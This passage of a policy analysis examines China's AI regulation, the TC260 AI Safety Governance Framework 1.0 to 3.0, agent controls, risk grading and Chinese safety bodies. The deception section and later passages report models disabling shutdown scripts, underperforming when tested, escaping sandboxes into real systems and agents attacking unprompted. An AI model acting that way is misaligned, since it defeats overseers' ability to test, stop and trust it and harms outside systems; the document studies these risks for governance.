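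Two months after the research pledge, the State Council sounded more eager to legislate. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* translates the plan's preface, which promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and to improve laws on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) also reports this promise. The word "comprehensive" brings the plan closer to the language of 2023 and 2024, but the preface promises only to speed up legislative work, which falls short of proposing a bill.

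The scholars kept drafting, and in spring 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined ten changes for version 4.0 of its Model AI Law. According to Concordia AI's newsletter #26, one change addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. Developers would have to monitor and assess their models and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another change would apply these duties to agents. A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI improves. It wants safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

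Neither text has official standing, and Concordia AI thinks it is unclear whether or when China will pass a comprehensive law. If it does, Concordia AI thinks the law is more likely than before to cover extreme risks. The lack of a law therefore leaves a larger gap in frontier safety than in content control, which the CAC already regulates in detail.

### AI Plus

While a general AI law was pending, the government pushed hard to spread the technology. In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government. According to Sinocism, the headline target is more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The target counts smart devices together with agents, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards it.

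AI Plus shapes the safety documents. The CAC official introduced the agent policy as a way to carry out the programme, and Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes it as a critical step towards the 70% target. The same agencies often write both the safety documents and the plans to promote AI. The CAC and the industry ministry were among the eight bodies behind CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a January plan to promote AI in factories. Dong and Wang point out that AI Plus also calls for faster development of companion apps. The CAC published its draft on the dangers of those apps a few months later.

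Lawmaking also serves the economic plan. China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) reports that the NPC Standing Committee wants more legislation in key and emerging areas to support the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Beijing has still intervened in the agent business, though to protect a strategic industry rather than to make agents safe. About two weeks before the agent policy, it blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

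### Patience or restraint

Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, argues that China is legislating in steps. In two essays in 2025 she wrote that legislative plans aren't fixed and that AI calls for changes across the legal system. A comprehensive law would come after lawmakers add AI provisions to laws they are already revising, such as provisions on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, and agencies issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules.

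Events since then fit her account fairly well. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is on the legislature's agenda for 2026, and in July the standards authority approved a mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems. The companion rules, a good example of a small, fast measure, went from draft to final text in less than four months. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) reviews the rules added since 2022 and concludes that the regulatory system has basically taken shape.

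Beijing may also be holding back for much the same reason as Western governments, to avoid burdening an industry it wants to grow. Geopolitechs interprets the agent policy this way, saying that the government acknowledges the risks but does not intend to miss the industrial opportunity. The official wording on legislation is consistent with this explanation, since it regularly describes the purpose as AI's "healthy development". On this view, China's missing law resembles Britain's missing bill. Neither is a retreat, because neither government removed a duty, but China kept adding narrower binding rules in the meantime.

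The two explanations are compatible, since a government can legislate in steps because it wants growth. The order in which rules became binding suggests restraint where growth is at stake. Companion apps can harm children and family life, but they are a small part of the economy that AI Plus is meant to build, so strict rules for them do little to slow growth. Agents are central to the 70% target and much closer to the danger of losing control, yet the government chose a policy without penalties for them. However, agents are also newer and harder to write rules for, and the standards authority approved the project for a mandatory standard within two months of the policy.

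The content of that standard should help settle the matter. If it requires developers to show they can stop an agent, and applies to agents still in testing, that would be strong evidence for Zhang's view. If it arrives late, or covers little beyond data protection and content, the case for restraint will be much stronger.

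## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

China has not yet finished its mandatory standard for agents. The best guide to what such standards might cover is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and suggested remedies. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The latest version lists deceiving testers and refusing to shut down among the flaws of existing AI, which no binding Chinese rule described so far does.

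### Who drafts it and what force it has

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Its stated purpose was to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC organised the release and that TC260 gathered comments from across the AI field to make the text practical and acceptable to industry. It calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" and not a new hard law.

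TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies in all. The CAC guided the work, so the agency most likely to enforce any later rule helped to shape the advice. The government also uses the document abroad. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry cited it the day after the release, when reporters asked about American warnings of catastrophe.

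Regulators can't fine a company just for ignoring the Framework. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that they may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, and that companies will win users' trust by following it. Both incentives are weakest for a laboratory testing an unreleased model, because it has no users to reassure and no product to register under the generative-AI measures.

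None of the three versions created a duty, a power or a public body, so the Framework by itself does not count as a tightening under the definition used here. Its practical effect depends on how regulators and standards committees use it.

### From recommendation to standard

Labelling moved the fastest from recommendation to legal duty, taking less than a year. In version 1.0, TC260 called for standards on labelling AI output, with explicit and implicit labels that would follow content from creation to distribution. Five days later, the CAC published draft labelling rules. The final rules and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 followed in March 2025, and both took effect that September.

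The Framework also can't have been the origin of that duty, because five days is too short to draft national labelling rules. The CAC must have been preparing them while TC260 was finishing version 1.0. The Framework announced work that was already under way, so it is useful for predicting regulation but is weaker evidence that its advice produces regulation.

For AI agent identity, the standard came first. China issued GB/Z 185-2026, an agent identity standard, before TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 then built on that standard with a scheme covering an agent's whole life cycle.

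Some items in the Framework match standards, but it isn't clear whether one influenced the other. In version 3.0, TC260 lists poor annotation (the labelling of examples for a model to learn from) as a risk, and attributes it to incomplete instructions, poorly qualified staff and mistakes. A recommended standard from 2025, GB/T 45674-2025, covers the safety of annotation for generative AI. The law firm Han Kun considers it a useful technical reference but warns that meeting it doesn't prove that a product is fit for a particular use. The 2023 generative-AI measures had already required companies to write annotation rules and train annotators, so the Framework probably restated an existing concern.

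According to OhmyNews, the Framework's recommendations are meant to become national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally companies' own practice. Labelling moved through these stages quickly because the CAC wanted it and engineers knew how to do it. The circuit breakers that TC260 recommended in version 2.0, to stop an AI system in an emergency, have not made similar progress, and the planned agent standard is their best chance of doing so.

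### The common structure

All three versions begin with principles, classify the risks, and then set out technical countermeasures, governance measures and guidance for the people involved. The 2024 version had four principles: tolerating innovation within safe limits, regulating flexibly according to risk, combining technical and managerial controls, and cooperating internationally. Version 2.0 added a fifth, on preventing loss of control.

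The framework sorts risks into three classes by origin. Inherent risks, such as false statements by a model, biased data or a flaw in a chip, come from the technology itself. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or for bad purposes. Secondary risks, also called derivative risks, are AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. Wen explains that version 1.0 concentrated on the first two classes, and 2.0 expanded to cover secondary risks such as the challenge to employment.

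Version 1.0's treatment of weapons shows how the parts fit together. TC260 listed the danger that AI would let non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a risk of use. Its technical countermeasure was to keep sensitive data from those fields out of the training set. Its governance measures included registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold. The guidance at the end addressed developers, service providers and users separately. In version 3.0, TC260 arranges this guidance by activity, since one company may do all four: developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it and using it.

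| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future scenario in which AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same scenario after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle on prevention | Reported behaviour of existing models; recursive self-improvement in the preface |
| CBRN misuse | AI could lower the expertise needed to make weapons | Extremists and terrorists could gain weapons knowledge | The opening principles call for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risks |
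| Cyberattack | A tool for human attackers | A tool for human attackers | A separate class, including attacks that an agent starts by itself |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Misuse recognised, with few remedies | Users can remove safeguards, and no repair reaches every copy; some uses ruled out |
| Agents | No separate class | No separate class | A separate class and a nine-page appendix |
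| Labour | A brief mention of changing attitudes to employment | Employment among the secondary risks | Effects on the structure of society among the secondary risks |
| Risk grading | A general call to grade systems | Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale | The same dimensions, with five levels and rules for each industry |

### Version 2.0 and the principle of preventing loss of control

TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility in 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarizes the passage, in which TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, TC260 added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. This makes the scenario more urgent, because regulators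 who plan for gradual progress might not have time to respond.

The new principle was "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that it was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". *Anquan* may be ambiguous, but the reference to human survival makes the principle hard to read as another phrase for content control.

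The proposed remedies were weaker than the description of the risk. A circuit breaker works if an operator notices the problem in time and the system is still running on machines that the operator controls. In TC260's scenario, AI makes a sudden leap in ability and then replicates itself, so there may be copies elsewhere by the time someone presses the button. Stopping the system early would require tests that detect the dangerous ability before the leap has consequences.

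Version 2.0 had a similar gap on open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, noted the growing concern about misuse of these models but found little substance in the proposed remedy. The problem is difficult for any government because a company can update the safeguards on a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but can't restore safeguards that people have removed from copies of a model on thousands of private computers.

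TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) concedes this point, listing among the weaknesses of open models that users can remove, weaken or bypass safeguards and that there is no way to repair all copies at once. In a state television interview with Wen, published as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer describes 3.0 as setting red lines for people who download and use these models. Such red lines may help a bank or a hospital write its internal rules, but they will do little to stop a criminal who downloads a model to do what they prohibit.

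In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models, saying that a single company designs their safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them. These complaints are convenient for an industry that promotes open weights, but the one about audits is fair, and it applies equally to any Chinese company that keeps its best model closed.

### Deception and resistance to shutdown

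In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn and optimise themselves and go through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the technology's speed and direction. It calls for attention and vigilance but doesn't propose slowing down.

The section on model risks is more specific. It lists models that break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. They may also deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box then gives three kinds of cases that the industry has reported:

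- A user told a model to shut down, and the model changed or disabled the shutdown script so that it could continue its task.
- A model recognised that it was in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model exploited weaknesses in its test environment to improve its score, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside.

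TC260 names no company, but the last case closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face two months earlier.

The placement of these risks in the framework matters as much as the wording. Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among the ethical problems, as a future danger. Version 3.0 lists deception and resistance to shutdown under inherent model risks, alongside false statements and injected instructions. TC260 still includes escape from human control among the secondary risks, but it now also treats early forms of it as faults in today's products. Regulators can more easily ask developers to test for such faults than regulate a predicted danger.

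The evidence in the box is thin, however. TC260 relies on industry reports and doesn't give model names, test conditions or how often the behaviour occurred. These details matter because a model that disables a shutdown script once in a test designed to provoke it is a different problem from one that does so regularly in ordinary use. TC260's reliance on other people's results is also consistent with Sheehan and Singer's judgement that China lagged in its capacity to evaluate frontier risks.

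TC260 correctly concludes from the cases that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests. This is a serious problem for China's registration system, in which a company assesses its chatbot with a fixed bank of questions. A model that recognises the test could give acceptable answers and then behave differently with customers. Adding more questions wouldn't solve this. Assessors would need to disguise the tests, examine the model's internal workings or monitor it after release.

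### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Version 3.0 also gives AI's effect on cybersecurity its own class of risk, with three parts. Attackers can now describe a complex attack in ordinary language and have AI carry it out, or build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defences that depend on fixed rules and known malware samples may fail against attacks that adapt. An agent working towards a legitimate goal may independently form the intention to attack.

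The third part is the important change because it covers attacks without a human attacker. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites, and one site requires a password. The agent finds a flaw in the login page and exploits it because that is the quickest way to get the prices, even though nobody asked it to break in. TC260 warns that in serious cases such behaviour could suddenly cause large-scale incidents. According to a second box, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken through the limits of their test environments.

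American policy also concentrates on cyber abilities, and the June executive order uses them to decide which models qualify for voluntary testing. But the order starts from a model's capabilities, while this part of 3.0 also covers what a model might do unprompted. Both matter, because a weak model with harmful tendencies may do little damage, and criminals can still misuse a powerful model that never acts without permission.

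### The agent appendix

The appendix on agents fills nine of the 47 pages of Chinese text. The main chapters divide agent risks into four groups: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. The appendix offers a way to manage these risks throughout an agent's life. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the stages that 3.0 covers as design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement.

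OhmyNews compares the appendix to personnel management. Take a hospital in Chengdu that uses an agent to order medical supplies. It would apply the four main recommendations roughly like this:

1. **Identity.** The agent gets its own identity. It doesn't borrow a nurse's login, so the records show which orders came from the agent and which from staff.
2. **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the permissions that its job requires. It can read stock levels and order from approved suppliers, but it can't open patient records or the payroll.
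3. **Human approval.** High-risk operations wait for a person. An order for gloves goes through automatically, while a large order for a controlled drug stops until a manager approves it.
4. **Retirement.** When the hospital replaces the agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes left running. Otherwise a forgotten program could keep a working password for years.

These are ordinary security practices, and their main strength is that an inspector can check them, for example by testing whether an old password still works. Nobody can inspect a general promise to keep AI under human control, so the appendix is the part of 3.0 that a committee could most easily turn into a standard.

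Whether the recommendations would restrain a capable agent depends on who enforces them. If the hospital only tells its agent not to open patient records, an agent that misunderstands its task may open them anyway. The Huxiu commentary argues that training a model to behave is only a soft constraint, and that a separate control layer should check every tool call before it runs. It also describes a rule that when one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first. Without that rule, the ordering agent could get around its own limits by passing a task to an agent with more authority.

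Separate controls can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. Least privilege reduces the damage an escaped agent can do with its own credentials, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with new ones it finds.

### Grading a bank's agent

TC260 tells regulators and companies to match their safeguards to the level of risk. It grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. OhmyNews reports that the scale has five levels and that industry rules are to supply the detail.

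Suppose a national bank gives 30 million customers an agent that can freeze cards and pay refunds. The scenario is finance, where mistakes cost people money and the registration standard already treats poor answers as a separate risk. The agent's intelligence is fairly high because it plans several steps and uses the bank's systems without waiting for staff. The scale is very large. All three dimensions raise the grade, so a reasonable assessor might choose the fourth level and reserve the fifth for systems whose failure could kill people or disrupt the country.

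The grades below are illustrations, because the final level would depend on the industry's own rules.

| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chatbot that only gives opening hours | Low stakes | Low | 30 million users | 1 or 2 |
| Bank agent that freezes cards and pays refunds | High stakes | Fairly high | 30 million users | 4 |
| Unreleased frontier model in a laboratory | Research, no customers | Very high | 50 staff | Anywhere from 2 to 5 |

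The bank could lower its agent's grade by limiting what the agent does. If staff had to approve every refund, for example, the agent would act less independently and a mistake would do less damage. This is sensible because it rewards the bank for making the product safer.

The laboratory's model is much harder to grade. It is the most capable of the three, but it has no customers and very few users, so two of the three dimensions lower its grade. The principle that sets out the dimensions doesn't specify how to combine them. Averaging them could place the model below the bank's agent, while grading by the most alarming dimension alone would place it at the top. The second method is clearly better for frontier AI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in testing and served no customers.

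OhmyNews sees a broader difference here, with Americans asking how powerful a model is and the Chinese asking what AI does. The Chinese approach works well for the bank, whose agent has a fixed job, but less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what it will do until someone tries it.

### Ideology and export controls

The Framework's idea of risk is also wider than the Western one in ways that have little to do with capability. OhmyNews finds that 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks in the American debate and then adds several that American documents leave out. These include:

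- illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security;
- cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to manipulate what a population believes;
- "information cocoons", in which people's own choices and personalised algorithms shut out other views;
- damage to cultural diversity;
- an "intelligence gap" between those with and without AI;
- the strain on carbon targets.

Some of these would fit easily into a European document, but ideological security would not. None of the Western laws described earlier treats a threat to the governing party's ideas as an AI safety risk, whereas China's registration test puts violations of "core socialist values" first. The Framework's warnings about runaway AI add to the political items and haven't replaced them.

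Version 3.0 also treats foreign export controls as a safety risk. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut off the AI supply chain, which could leave China without chips, software, tools or services. The obvious target is the United States. Version 1.0 contained almost the same complaint, though OhmyNews calls it the most notable clause in 3.0. The appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

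The concern behind the complaint is reasonable, since a hospital that depends on AI could be in trouble if it suddenly lost access to replacement chips or security updates. But TC260 classifies this as an inherent risk of the technology, alongside hardware flaws and stolen model weights, even though an embargo is a government decision. A month later, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on large models, citing safety and controllability. This also made the classification look awkward, because by the Framework's reasoning those controls could be a safety risk for everyone else.

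### Innovation as the first task

The opening principles of version 3.0 call the promotion of AI innovation the "first task". The same sentence calls preventing safety risks the "starting point and end point" of governance, so a reader could quote it to support either priority. The 2024 version put them in the same order. TC260's growing concern about loss of control hasn't displaced the economic goal, so the Framework is a poor example of a government putting safety ahead of growth.

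Regulatory sandboxes are the clearest attempt to serve both aims. There, a company tests a new product under supervision, with some relief from the usual rules. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computer environment, such as the ones that models have escaped from.) TC260 wants regulatory sandboxes to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and to leave room for error. OhmyNews reports that 3.0 provides for entry criteria in each field and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability.

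A trial of delivery robots in one district would suit this approach, because the city could limit their speed and call them back. A sandbox for a model with dangerous hacking skills would need much stronger barriers. A promise of reduced liability could also encourage a company to take risks that fall on outsiders. TC260 sets a limit in principle by calling for timely action against anything that threatens the public, national security or human survival. The usefulness of that limit depends on someone deciding beforehand what counts as such a threat.

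### Thresholds, duties to halt and audits

A capability threshold provides that decision. A developer might commit, for example, to extra safeguards once a model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The grading scheme instead combines intelligence with scenario and scale, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability without moving to a higher grade. The proposal in 1.0 to register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning power came closer, but TC260 gave no figure, and registration still depends on whether a service is open to the public. California's law and the US Commerce Department's draft reporting rule of 2024 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can at least tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

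The framework can't impose a duty to halt because it isn't binding. TC260 recommends ways to interrupt an AI system, but a company that discovers deception or resistance to shutdown doesn't have to stop training or delay a launch. The CAC can suspend a public service that breaks its rules, and the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither power automatically stops training that is under way, so this gap isn't unique to China.

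China's approach includes some independent auditing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a three-layer assessment system: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators conduct reviews and spot checks. On paper, this is at least as thorough as the White House accord, under which each company is to hire its own auditor by 31 December 2026, but Li gives no date for the Chinese system. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that China relies on outside tests and duties on developers, and hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

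The quality of those tests is the larger worry. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC centre that helped to draft 3.0, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Without such tests, a third party can check that a company has filled in its self-assessment correctly, but not whether its safeguards would stop a model that was trying to get around them.

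## China's new AI safety bodies

The assessment system planned under version 3.0 of the Framework depends on third parties to verify companies' own tests, and China has several bodies that could do some of this work. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. CnAISDA doesn't appear to test models itself. Some of its member institutions do, but none is known to have a legal right to examine a company's model before release.

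### From rival bids to a network

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park that China also attended. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts who then wanted a counterpart. The group includes Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed international statements about extreme AI risks before CnAISDA existed.

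By 2024 several institutions wanted to become China's AI safety institute. Websites appeared claiming to represent one, and in September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Shanghai's city government set up a safety lab in July and Beijing's did so in September, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of that year.

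No single Chinese institution was the obvious counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) compared Chinese institutions with the two institutes on three functions: research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence each covered all three.

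A network let the government back all of the institutions. Singer and colleagues argue that it also kept the Party's options open, because no single institution gained a claim to run frontier AI policy. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so this structure alone doesn't show that China wasn't serious.

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The international network of safety institutes had started without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the new body as a bid to be included in international discussions of AI safety. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a "network", which is more accurate than the English "association".

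CnAISDA's founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the three institutions that Elmgren and Guest had rated most broadly. The most surprising founder is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent development interests. The founders do not include the CAC, which runs the registration system, or TC260, which writes its test, so CnAISDA has no direct way to turn a finding into a rule.

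### CnAISDA's work at home and abroad

When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA didn't seem to have its own staff, research teams or budget. It used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues found it little changed that autumn. Their AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

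Its founding document calls for international cooperation on early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The second goal is in tension with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models. Fu defended open models in an article announcing the association, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

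For the first few months, the only evidence of official backing came from CnAISDA's own leaders. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. But "support" could mean anything from regular funding to permission to speak for China, and Singer and colleagues still considered CnAISDA's relationship with the government ambiguous after Huo's statement.

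Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first major public event since Paris, a three-hour session at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. None of the conference's main sessions had previously focused on AI safety. At the event, CnAISDA released an updated set of voluntary company pledges, its clearest domestic activity so far. But CAICT and its industry alliance had already produced the first version, so CnAISDA mainly gave the pledges a larger audience.

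At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated tests for frontier models and named loss of control over long tasks as one of three main risks. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

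The organisers' account mentions no joint test or agreement with a foreign institute. By comparison, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. American politics makes such an agreement with CnAISDA harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founders, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but it probably discourages American researchers from working with the academy.

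CnAISDA's influence on Chinese policy is hard to establish. The Carnegie Endowment study cites the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI as a sign that the group may be helping to shape policy. However, the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which CnAISDA doesn't name as a founder. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human control. Leaders may well have heard such warnings without CnAISDA's help.

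### Beijing's city institute

Beijing's municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng Yi directs. Beijing Normal University describes the institute as a "new type of research and development institution" that works with research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and three universities, and with companies such as RealAI. The description gives no figures for staff or budget.

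Beijing-AISI has published ForesightSafety Bench, a collection of tests, some of which place a model in a simulated computer system where it could exceed its permissions or ignore an order to stop. These tests are much more relevant to loss of control than the registration test's questions about political content.

Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The report assesses how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks and finds most of them stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

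The conference has close ties to the CAC, so these ideas could reach the regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* made the same point about the conference's 2025 safety report, but noted that official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. The 2026 report also states that it doesn't represent the position of any institution or country.

Beijing has opened other bodies with similar names. One is a city laboratory, led by the Institute of Automation, for AI safety and "superalignment", which means keeping systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. Another is a testing centre for data and AI security, which opened in the city's Mentougou district in March 2026. The Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) describes the centre as support for local industry and does not mention frontier risks. Counting new institutions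 would therefore exaggerate China's capacity to test AI systems for catastrophic risks.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has come closer to doing the work of the Western institutes. Its director, Zhou Bowen, advocates a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with tests of 18 large models. The framework covers biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. AI45Lab, the laboratory's site for this research, describes a later update, F1.5.

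Its researchers used Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI released in 2024. Using the same tools makes results easier to compare across countries, and sharing Inspect required no diplomatic agreement.

The laboratory also develops AI, including a reasoning model called SafeWork-R1, so its researchers understand the technology well, but it isn't a neutral judge of the industry. Concordia AI's reporting on the laboratory also needs some caution because Concordia co-wrote the risk framework. AI Frontiers calls the work a significant step forward but considers Chinese risk evaluation far less mature than American or British evaluation.

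Zhou's committee work may eventually matter more than these publications. He chairs a standards group that first met in March 2026. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team CNCERT, the police ministry's research institute and a state security evaluation centre. According to Concordia AI, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. If the group writes tests for dangerous capabilities into a standard, regulators could use them even though the laboratory has no authority over companies.

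CAICT is closer to government because it belongs to the industry ministry. It launched a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Singer and colleagues report that CnAISDA's testing members test models both for output that the government considers harmful to China's image and for help with dangerous chemicals, but that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. CAICT's parent ministry is also responsible for growing the industry, which could make it reluctant to publish embarrassing results.

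Neither institution is known to have a right to inspect a company's unreleased model. A developer could invite CAICT to test one, but could also refuse to allow testing. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models. The system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government".

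### Compared with UK AISI and CAISI

The British and American institutes also depend on cooperation.

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Access to unreleased models | Published evaluations | Power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network of existing institutions, with government support | No separate budget apparent in 2025 | No known arrangement | None known of its own | None |
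| Beijing-AISI | Research institution under a city bureau | Amount unclear | No known arrangement | ForesightSafety Bench | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Amount unclear | Its own models; others only by consent | Tests of 18 models in 2025, and later updates | None, though its director chairs a standards group |
| CAICT | Research institute under MIIT | Amount unclear | Only by consent | Several test programmes, with uneven detail | None, though it advises MIIT |
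| UK AISI | Government institute without powers of compulsion | £50 million a year at its founding | Yes, by agreement with developers | Frequent, including cyber tests of GPT-5.5 | None |
| CAISI | Government centre within NIST | Federal, through NIST | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Some, including a report on China's GLM-5.2 | None |

None of the six can stop a release, so legal power explains little of the difference between the Chinese bodies and the Western institutes. The Western institutes have better access and more resources. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and UK AISI has over 100 full-time staff, according to the Carnegie Endowment study. CnAISDA has nothing comparable, and its members have no known standing agreements to examine China's leading models before launch.

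CnAISDA is only loosely equivalent to the Western AI safety institutes. It can represent China at a meeting of safety institutes, and it focuses more on catastrophic risks than some newer institutes do. Singer and colleagues point out that neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when announcing its institute. But CnAISDA doesn't test frontier models itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT do some of that testing, but without the regular early access to models that makes the Western institutes useful.

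The CAC has power over public launches, which all six bodies lack, but it has shown little expertise in frontier risks. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues to add Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations to registration would combine the CAC's power with the laboratory's expertise, and would probably achieve more than creating another institute.

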